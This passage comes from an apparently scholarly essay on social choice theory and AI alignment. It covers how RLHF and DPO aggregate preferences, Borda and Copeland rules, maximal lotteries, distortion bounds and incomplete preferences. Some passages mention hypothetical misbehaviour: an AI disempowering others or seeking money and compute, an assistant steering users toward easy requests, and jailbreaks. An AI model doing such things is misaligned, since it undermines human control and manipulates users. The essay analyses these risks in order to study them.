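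Mishra's example has the same structure as the nine-voter example. Of the raters, 30% rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, 2 beats 3 by 75 to 25, and 3 beats 1 by 70 to 30. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, 1 over 2, and returns the ranking 2, 3, 1, which will disappoint some raters but doesn't let any single rater dictate the result.

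Mishra's example for Sen's theorem doesn't produce a paradox. Two raters rank the statements that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and concludes that this is inconsistent. But those two preferences give the consistent order 2, 3, 1, which also respects the only preference the raters share, for 3 over 1. The first rater could complain that this order is exactly the other's ranking, but Sen's theorem doesn't address that complaint.

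A correct example would still not support the claim that every system must fail every user. Sen proved that any rule protecting two people's private choices will conflict with unanimity for some possible preferences, but people's actual preferences may not be among them. If users care only about their own conversations, a chatbot can avoid what one user considers racist language in her conversations and follow another user's standards in his. The problem remains when everyone must share one policy, or when people care what the chatbot tells others.

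An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the more general point that requiring guarantees to hold in every case can rule out methods that would work well on realistic data. Such methods can also fail badly, however, when conditions change or people start to manipulate them. How much Arrow's theorem matters in practice therefore depends partly on how often real preferences contain cycles.

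Mishra's recommendation to build systems for particular groups doesn't depend on the theorems. Conitzer and colleagues also consider letting groups with different values have their own systems, as diners who disagree can go to different restaurants. But separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, and systems with incompatible goals might come into conflict. A national government may also need a single system for all its citizens, who would then have to agree on a rule.

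## What training on human comparisons already aggregates

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses, and the reward model has to combine their judgments into one set of scores even when they disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on which voting rule this training amounts to and where it goes wrong.

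### How comparisons become scores

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer y to z with probability

σ(r(y) - r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the loss

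L(r) = -Σ log σ(r(winner) - r(loser)),

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons.

Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons and that each response to a prompt can have any score. Raising r(y) slightly makes y's recorded wins more likely under the model and its recorded losses less likely. At the minimum these two effects balance, which happens when y's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

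Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) - r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y, z).

Both sums run over the responses z that annotators could compare with y. P(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and D(z) is how often z comes up. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the average of P(y, z) weighted by D(z). The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

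Halpern and colleagues trace the balance equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the link to the Borda rule for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B gets 7 Borda points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. If annotators compare every pair equally often, solving the balance equations gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and -1.24 for C. The reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A to B. No set of three scores fits all three pairwise proportions, and B's unanimous win over C raises its score above A's.

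This isn't obviously a mistake, since two of the five annotators rank A last and none ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority supports. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### From scores to behaviour

In the second stage of training, developers reward the language model for high-scoring responses and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, the ideal result of this trade-off is a model that gives y with probability proportional to

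π₀(y) · e^(β · r(y)),

where β controls how hard the developers push towards high rewards. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equally often. With β = 1, the tuned model gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 10, it gives B about 95% of the time. Heavy optimisation can therefore turn a one-point Borda lead, on a question that split the annotators 3 to 2 the other way, into an almost invariable answer.

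Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but has the same ideal result. It ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores, but it generally doesn't raise their probabilities in proportion to those scores, contrary to what *Aggregation* claims. With β = 1, for example, B's probability rises to 1.36 times A's, although B has only 7 points to A's 6.

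Many developers change the rule before training begins by asking several annotators about the same pair and keeping only the majority's answer. They discard the size of the majority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on these labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so this step changes the system's answer from B to A. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%, and it would leave all three answers tied in the nine-voter cycle from the previous section.

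### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda rule's weakness with duplicate options carries over to reward models. Suppose the language model generates four phrasings of B, along with one A and one C, and annotators are evenly split between the phrasings. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other five responses. Each version of B wins 40% against A, 50% against each of the three other versions and 100% against C, for an average of 58%. A is now ahead, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

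In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the rewards of existing responses, and that the copy and the original get nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard loss, with the usual penalty on large rewards, doesn't meet this requirement.

Their repair is a weighted loss. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, so that a group of similar answers counts for about as much as one answer. In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, and the top-right response has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy a tenth of a side away brings the combined weight of the two to 0.42, and this change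 gets smaller as the copy gets closer to the original.

The weighted loss is provably robust to near-copies if annotators value similar responses similarly and the data contain the true win rate for every pair. But someone has to decide what counts as similar. Developers typically convert each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" might be close together by this measure, even though people would value them differently.

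Procaccia and colleagues also tested both losses on neural networks, using descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions that emphasised romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those that emphasised art overtook them once the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers didn't use the reward models to tune a chatbot. They say the experiment doesn't indicate how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

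### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the Borda rule ranks the preferred response higher, and so does a reward model that can score each response independently. Real reward models calculate all their scores with one set of parameters. This lets them score responses that nobody has compared, but changing one score also changes others.

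*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. It proves that for any loss in a wide class, including the Bradley-Terry loss, the best-fitting reward can reverse a unanimous preference, even when the data include every annotator's view on every pair of responses.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen with only one annotator if the size of the weights is limited. To illustrate with invented numbers and labels, suppose she values politeness twice as much as detail.

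| Response | Detail | Politeness | Value to her (0.5 × detail + politeness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

She ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The weights that minimise the loss are then about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for politeness, because two of the three comparisons are between responses that differ greatly in detail. With these weights, C scores -0.094 and B scores 0, so the reward model ranks B above C, contrary to her ranking. This error on two similar responses allows a better fit to the other two comparisons.

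With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit because disagreement keeps them from growing large. If some annotators prefer more detail and others less, a large weight on detail in either direction makes one group's answers very unlikely under the model.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reversal can still occur with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on its parameters. For a polynomial of degree d, the proof places d(d + 1) + 2 responses in carefully chosen positions, or 4 responses for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common or that a large reward model trained on ordinary data reverses unanimous preferences.

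Hollender and Kraiczy concede that large groups of human annotators will seldom be unanimous. They think the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model could then score one response above another that was better on every principle.

One fix is to replace the loss function. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) credits Ge and colleagues with a linear rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking where the majorities are consistent. The paper relaxes their linear model and examines the trade-offs of imposing these two conditions.

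Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep the loss, since developers already train with it, and change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every comparison. In the example above, such data would stop the large differences in detail from dominating the fit. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions, so the theorem is mainly a reason to try selecting or reweighting them. Even with ideal data, the reward can contradict a consistent majority.

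### Randomising when majorities form a cycle

A reward model gives each response one score, which always produces a ranking, so it has to break any majority cycle somewhere. An alternative is to keep the comparisons as they are and choose a probability distribution over responses. A maximal lottery is a distribution with this property: if we draw one response from it and one from any other distribution, on average at least half of annotators prefer the lottery's response.

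Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses in the lottery. Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery gains when it draws C and loses equally when it draws B, so c ≥ b. The same reasoning for rivals that always answer B or always answer C gives a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so all three probabilities must be 1/3.

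When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities differ too. In the earlier medical example, direct advice beat an explanation of the choices by 6 to 3, the explanation beat a referral to a doctor by 7 to 2, and the referral beat direct advice by 5 to 4. The maximal lottery gives direct advice a probability of 5/9, the explanation 1/9 and the referral 3/9. The explanation gets the least, although it ties for the highest Borda score, because the referral beats direct advice by only one vote, and a small probability of the explanation is enough to keep the referral from beating the lottery on average.

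When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always chooses it. In the five-annotator example, it would always answer A, unlike a standard reward model. The lottery therefore does not protect minorities, and would always serve coffee to the earlier group of seven coffee drinkers and three tea drinkers.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and treat it as the scoring rule of a game between two versions of the system. They look for a version that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

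π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)],

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π′. For one prompt with finitely many responses, and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. A computer can find it exactly by linear programming. With open-ended text this is impossible, so developers have the system play against earlier versions of itself and approach the solution gradually.

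If the medical chatbot answers at random, two patients who ask the same question may get different responses, one a referral and the other direct advice, for no reason either could find in their own case. A user who dislikes an answer can keep asking until a different one comes up. The lottery also doesn't remove the majority's complaint, because whichever response it draws in the symmetric cycle, two-thirds of annotators would have preferred another particular response. Its guarantee applies only before the draw, which may be good enough for poems or restaurant suggestions but is harder to defend for medical advice, where someone acts on a single answer.

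Exact copies don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### How much people care

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, because of this, no method can guarantee an estimate of the annotators' average rewards within any fixed margin of error, even with two annotators, two responses and perfect data on how often each response wins.

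Noise in people's answers helps a little. If someone hardly cares which response she gets, she may pick either one, whereas if she cares a lot she will be consistent. The size of a majority then carries some information about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far this helps. They assume that each annotator has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to z with probability

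σ(η · (u(y) - u(z))).

The sharpness parameter η determines how reliably people choose what they prefer. With η = 1, someone who assigns utility 1 to y and 0 to z picks y 73% of the time. With η = 10, she almost always picks y, and a utility gap of only 0.1 is enough for her to pick the better option 73% of the time. Weak and strong preferences then lead to more similar choices, so it is harder to infer from those choices how strong a preference is.

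Their lower bound relies on cases like this one. Suppose η is 10 and 31.6% of annotators value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 68.4% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. But A's average utility is 0.316, while the others average 0.068. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response is A, however many annotators there are.

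Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, another response would give people five times as much utility on average. Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds for large η.

| Method | Tuned model free to change | Tuned model must stay near the original |
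|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | Between about η and a multiple of η² | At least exponential in η, with no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning thus has the best guarantee available from single comparisons. With η = 10, its distortion is at most about 5, while the proven upper bound for RLHF is about 25 even when the tuned model is free to change.

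The exponential result involves three responses, one of which annotators see constantly but the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits comparisons with that response well and the comparison between the other two badly. Since the tuned model must stay near the original, it is effectively limited to those two, and it picks the wrong one. This requires the responses that annotators see to differ greatly from those the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when they match.

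All these results are theorems about the worst case. They treat one prompt at a time and assume that training finds the ideal solution, so they don't show how much welfare any existing chatbot loses. The results also apply outside chatbot training. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous AI systems, has ranked them with the same Bradley-Terry method, so Gölz and colleagues warn that the top system may be much less useful on average than one below it.

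### Asking each person more than once

Collecting two comparisons from each annotator can reveal information that a single comparison cannot. In the example with η = 10, suppose each annotator compares two pairs and the noise in her two answers is independent. If both pairs include A, she favours A both times or rejects it both times in about 73% of cases. If the pairs share a different response and neither includes A, she favours or rejects the shared response both times in only half of cases. A method that tracked which annotator gave each answer could therefore identify A.

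With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people the population contains and how common each type is. Developers could then pursue aims other than the highest average utility, such as the highest product of utilities. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the two groups' utilities gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so the product rule would choose the first. The survey also describes work on having people choose the best of three responses, and on using the time they take to answer as a sign of how much they care.

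Asking each person more questions helps only if the rule uses the connections between that person's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each annotator makes, their lower bound still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote. Such rules include the Borda rule and maximal lotteries. If A's support in the example were slightly lower, A would lose every head-to-head vote but still have by far the highest average utility. More data would clarify, but not settle, the disagreement between someone who would choose A to maximize welfare and someone who would reject it because they want majorities to decide.

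Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a smaller change, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range can indicate that people are judging by different standards. They report that, in tests on trained language models, this method detected such differences in the data and made chatbots less vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safety training.

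### What people stand to gain or lose

An annotator's answer also doesn't record how the system's decisions will affect her. Suppose an AI system that distributes donated food can adopt a policy that raises two people's welfare by 1 each and lowers a third person's by 5. A majority of the three supports the policy, and a maximal lottery would always choose it, even though it lowers their total welfare by 3.

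Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make these stakes the object of choice. They describe each option by a list of features, such as how far the food travels and how poor its recipients are, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features. A system's impact is the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver, relative to choosing at random, over the decisions it will face in use. If θₙ is the list of person n's weights and ψ is the system's impact, her welfare is

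Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

which means multiplying each weight by the corresponding part of the impact and adding up the results.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least in the limit. Finding the system with the highest total welfare then becomes a standard optimisation problem, to which designers can add limits on how much any person or group may lose. If the third person in the food example stood to lose only 1.5, the policy would raise total welfare by 0.5, but a rule that nobody may lose more than 1 would still block it. They illustrate such rules with people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The main results are theorems and depend on the chosen features capturing what people care about.

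The approach requires knowing the size of each person's stakes, and people who know this have a reason to exaggerate them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a procedure gives nobody a reason to misreport only if it works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which impacts are on a person's menu, and the system delivers the one she likes best. One such procedure puts each decision to a vote, and another picks a person at random and follows her preferences. If someone multiplied all her reported stakes by ten, she would still like the same item best, so apart from ties, a procedure that is safe from exaggeration can't take account of how much she says she stands to lose.

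## Leaving some preferences unranked or disagreement unresolved

A reward model ranks even options that people have never ranked themselves. To illustrate values with no common measure, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may understand both lives well and still have no view on which is better. An AI adviser with a complete ranking would steer her and everyone else in her position towards the same option before they had formed a preference.

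Some people object to ranking certain things at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of the indignation people typically feel if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship, not a judgment that companionship is worth more. A system that put any price on such a person's marriage, however high, would misrepresent what she values.

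### The small-improvement argument

Raz also gave a standard example of options that can't be ranked. A woman could have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B), and neither seems better. If A and B were equally good, a legal career with slightly higher pay (A+), which is clearly better than A, would also be better than B. But A+ doesn't seem better than B. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better than the other. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Gustafsson's souring test for missing preferences works the same way, but makes an option slightly worse instead of slightly better.

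Perhaps one career really is better and she doesn't know enough to tell which. She would then be like someone guessing which of two sealed boxes is heavier. Both boxes have definite weights, but adding a few grams to one wouldn't reveal which is heavier. This explanation is hard to refute, since nobody knows everything about a career, but people also hesitate in this way between options they know well.

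John Broome thinks the difficulty comes from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. "Better than" may have borderline cases too, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Nicolas Espinoza objects that Raz's kind of example can't distinguish this vagueness from a real absence of ranking, because we would be equally reluctant to call A+ better than B in either case.

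Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Suppose we compare a range of legal careers, from dismal to wonderful, with the same musical career. If some legal careers in the middle were incommensurable with the musical one, the edge of that middle range would be vague. A legal career at the upper edge would definitely not be worse than the musical one, but it would be unclear whether it was better. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", this asymmetry is enough to make the legal career better, so there can be no such vague edge.

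In Luke Elson's counterexample, someone prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland isn't large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not the better destination, and it is unclear whether France is. France still isn't definitely better, because it isn't definitely large. Broome now accepts the counterexample but still thinks that vagueness is the best explanation of hard choices.

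Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, in addition to better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare that last sculptor with Mozart. Chang claims that a small difference between neighbours in the series shouldn't make comparison impossible, so we can compare Michelangelo with Mozart too, and they must be on a par. This claim about small differences is the weak point, because the same kind of reasoning leads from the premise that removing one grain never destroys a heap to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

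An AI adviser should behave differently depending on who is right. If the woman lacks information, the adviser should help her find out more about the careers. If "better" is vague, more facts won't help, and a complete ranking would draw an arbitrary line. If the careers are on a par, Chang thinks the woman can commit to one and so give herself new reasons to stay with it. An adviser that chose for her would take away that opportunity.

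Experiments give some reason to doubt that people have complete rankings. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that about half of the participants in two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of incomplete preferences. The inconsistency alone doesn't show whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or parity.

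### Ranking with a set of utility functions

Economists can represent incomplete preferences without losing the rankings that a person does have. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, under conditions close to the usual ones, a set of utility functions can represent such preferences exactly. A person finds gamble X at least as preferred as gamble Y when

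Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o) for every function u in the set.

If X scores higher on one function and Y on another, she doesn't rank them.

Suppose the dieter can score breakfasts for pleasure and for health but is sure only that pleasure deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. Each weight in that range gives one utility function. To find out whether one breakfast scores higher than another under all of them, it is enough to compare the two at 40% and 60%, because the scores change in a straight line between those weights.

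| Breakfast | Pleasure | Health | Score with 40% on pleasure | Score with 60% on pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Bacon with fresh coffee | 10 | 3 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Porridge | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Toast | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Toast scores lowest on every function, and plain bacon always scores lower than bacon with coffee. That leaves bacon with coffee and porridge. Porridge wins if pleasure gets 40% of the weight and loses if it gets 60%. The coffee improves the bacon slightly, but not enough to put it above the porridge on every function. If she later decided that pleasure deserved at least half the weight, bacon with coffee would win on every remaining function.

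Amartya Sen distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. The two remaining breakfasts are both maximal, but neither is best. A meal planner that would serve only a best option would serve nothing, which is worse than serving either breakfast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen holds that choosing any maximal option can be justified. Chang would agree about options on a par, but she thinks a choice between two options couldn't be objectively rational if no positive relation held between them.

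The functions in the set can be guesses about one correct ranking, or different ways of making a vague standard precise. They can also be all the rankings that are rationally permissible. This fits Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, in which two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems shouldn't have utility functions if they make high-stakes decisions about human lives, for example by allocating doctors' time or controlling weapons. Some assumptions of Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, so he worries more about results in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist.

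One of these results, by Gustaf Arrhenius, works roughly like this. It starts with a million people whose welfare is 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a much larger group whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 1, shouldn't make things worse, because it benefits everyone in the original group and adds only worthwhile lives. Giving everybody an equal welfare of 2 instead should be at least as good, if the added group is large enough. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is then clearly better. These three judgements imply that a huge population with very low welfare is better than the original million. But many people would insist that the million very happy people are at least as good, and the four judgements then form a cycle.

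Eckersley doesn't think designers can avoid the conflict by adding the competing aims together. If the exchange rate between total and average welfare is fixed, a technology that allowed a far larger population could make the average irrelevant. Learning from human supervisors wouldn't help either, because their pairwise choices would contain the same conflict. A designer could reject one of the four judgements, but Eckersley considers this irresponsible while people disagree about which one to reject.

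He proposes that the system leave some comparisons open, and proves that at least two in the cycle must stay open. If the system accepted the three steps and left open only the comparison between the million and the huge population, transitivity would still imply that the huge population is better.

Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to the comparisons. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in a cycle, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. With four judgements, at least one has at least a 25% chance of being violated. The system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision.

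Probabilities don't remove the need for a rule, though. If the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B are equally likely, then A is probably better than B, B than C, and C than A, just as in a majority cycle. If the system also had a common scale for how much was at stake under each ranking, it could average them into a single utility function, which is what Eckersley wanted to avoid.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others. He suggests that systems with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others are likely to threaten many different objectives. He offers no proof, but compares the first kind of system to totalitarian movements, which have often rested on moral certainty. However, a system that is uncertain which objective is right may still try to control money and computing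 power, because they help with most objectives.

### Roles, perspectives and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold an AI system to standards for each role it plays instead of aggregating preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant would help the woman choosing between two countries to understand both, without pretending to know which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that annotators already apply such standards when a developer asks them which response is less harmful, rather than describing what they want for themselves.

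The people a system affects would negotiate its standards. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that generated copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences favours allowing it, but terms that everyone could reasonably accept might give copyright holders a veto. If people can't agree and the system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own. If it does affect outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least settle on minimum safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But a designer who predicts such an agreement must decide who takes part and which objections are reasonable, so Seth Baum's questions about who gets a vote still apply.

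Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for gaps in an AI system's own preferences. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for completing an easy request and 5 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total. It then has an incentive to persuade users to make easy requests. They suggest that the assistant should rank two outcomes only if both involve the same requests at the same times. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no reason to prefer getting one request to getting another. This would remove the incentive to influence users' requests, but wouldn't give the assistant a reason to avoid influencing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale.

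Developers can also train a separate reward model for each value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and weight the models differently in different contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for systems with limited tasks. The same method can personalise a system if each user sets her own weights. This avoids imposing one ranking on everyone, but it still assigns each user a complete ranking, even though she may not have one.

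Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism in 2024. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the range of reasonable answers together. A steerable system answers from whatever perspective the user chooses, and a distributional system gives each answer about as often as people in a given population do. Asked whether eating meat is wrong, the Overton system would set out several positions, the steerable system could answer as a utilitarian would, and the distributional system would say yes about as often as people in that population do.

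*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should represent people's reasons as well as their choices, using "thick models of value". If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, their rankings show only that they disagree. A thick model could include the first group's belief that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second group's concern that harmful speech damages people's dignity and safety. The groups could then debate those reasons and perhaps find a policy that serves both.

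A thick model should also separate values from addictions and passing impulses, which can look the same in a record of clicks. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. But people often disagree about whether a wish is a value or an addiction, and the two groups may understand each other's reasons perfectly and still want different policies. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

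### Whether acting amounts to ranking

A meal planner has to serve something. If it serves porridge, a critic can claim that it has in effect ranked porridge above bacon, whatever its stated preferences.

A single choice doesn't reveal a ranking, though. A planner that ranked porridge higher would serve it every time, and an indifferent one would switch to bacon if the bacon came with coffee. A planner that left the two unranked could toss a coin, even with the coffee included. It could also ask the dieter to choose, which would be pointless if it already had her ranking.

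The critic has a better case when a system can't ask and uses the same default for everyone. If a million people haven't ranked law against music, and their adviser always recommends law, many more of them may become lawyers. The default then has much the same effect as ranking law above music, though no one has defended that ranking. Tossing a coin for each person avoids this bias but, like a maximal lottery, treats people in the same situation differently.

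Gaps also leave a system open to the milder form of the money pump, in which, for example, a woman gives up a legal career for a musical one and later gives up music for a slightly worse legal career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by citing Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who argue that an agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent following such a rule, which Petersen has formalised, would refuse the worse legal career after giving up the better one.

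This rule doesn't implicitly rank music above the worse legal career, because an agent that started with music and had never turned down the better legal career could still accept the worse one. Its choice depends on its history, so no fixed ranking of the three careers describes its behaviour. Gustafsson would reject the rule because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, but an agent that considers past options at least avoids the loss.

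The rule also requires memory, because if a chatbot starts every conversation afresh, someone could make each trade in a different conversation. And a system that acts for a person has to allow her to change her mind. Broome thinks it isn't irrational for someone to take the worse legal career if she repudiates her earlier choice, but finds it puzzling if she endorses both choices at once. An assistant would need to find out whether she still endorsed her earlier choice before it refused on her behalf.

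### How planning could fill the gaps

Armstrong expects agents without a utility function to change as they notice what they are losing. Planning ahead is one way this could happen, because an agent can rank plans even when it cannot rank their outcomes.

In an example adapted from Caspar Hare, a coin toss decides what the dieter eats. Plan X gives her bacon with coffee on heads and porridge with honey on tails. Plan Y gives her plain porridge on heads and plain bacon on tails. However the coin lands, she doesn't rank X's meal against Y's. But X offers the same chances of bacon and porridge as Y, with each slightly improved, so Hare concludes that she should choose X. Every utility function in her set also gives X a higher expected score.

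A system could settle some choices it would otherwise leave open by choosing a plan before it knows which options it will get. Suppose it has two utility functions and expects one of two equally likely offers. One would raise its score on the first function by 3 and lower its score on the second by 1, and the other would do the reverse. Neither offer alone is better than refusing on both functions. But a plan to accept whichever offer comes raises the expected score on both functions by 1, so it beats a plan to refuse. The system would then behave as if it were maximising the sum of the two functions. More generally, if a system has finitely many utility functions and can randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats on every function maximises some weighted sum of the functions.

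This is the best argument that consistent agents will come to act as if they had a utility function. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights in the sum. Many weights may lead to unbeaten plans, and choosing among those plans is as arbitrary as choosing between bacon and porridge. The agent also has to foresee the offers, and stick to its plan when accepting an offer looks no better than refusing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that for many utility functions, consistently finding the best choice would take an impractical amount of computation.

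When a system acts for someone else, filling the gaps in that person's preferences has a drawback even if it works. Fixed weights would capture gains that the dieter would want on every acceptable view of her values, but they would also impose an exchange rate between pleasure and health that she never had. A system could partly avoid this by ruling out plans that are worse than another plan on every acceptable view and letting her choose among the rest.

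### Who sets the limits

Someone still has to set a pluralist system's limits for everyone who uses it. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot needs a boundary between reasonable and unreasonable answers, and a steerable one needs a list of perspectives it will adopt.

This decision may be easier than choosing a complete ranking. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone bomb a clinic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a scale for ranking all outcomes. That seems right for disputes within the limits, but less so for disputes about the limits themselves. Someone who considers a view hateful may object to seeing it listed among the reasonable answers, while someone who holds that view may object to its exclusion.

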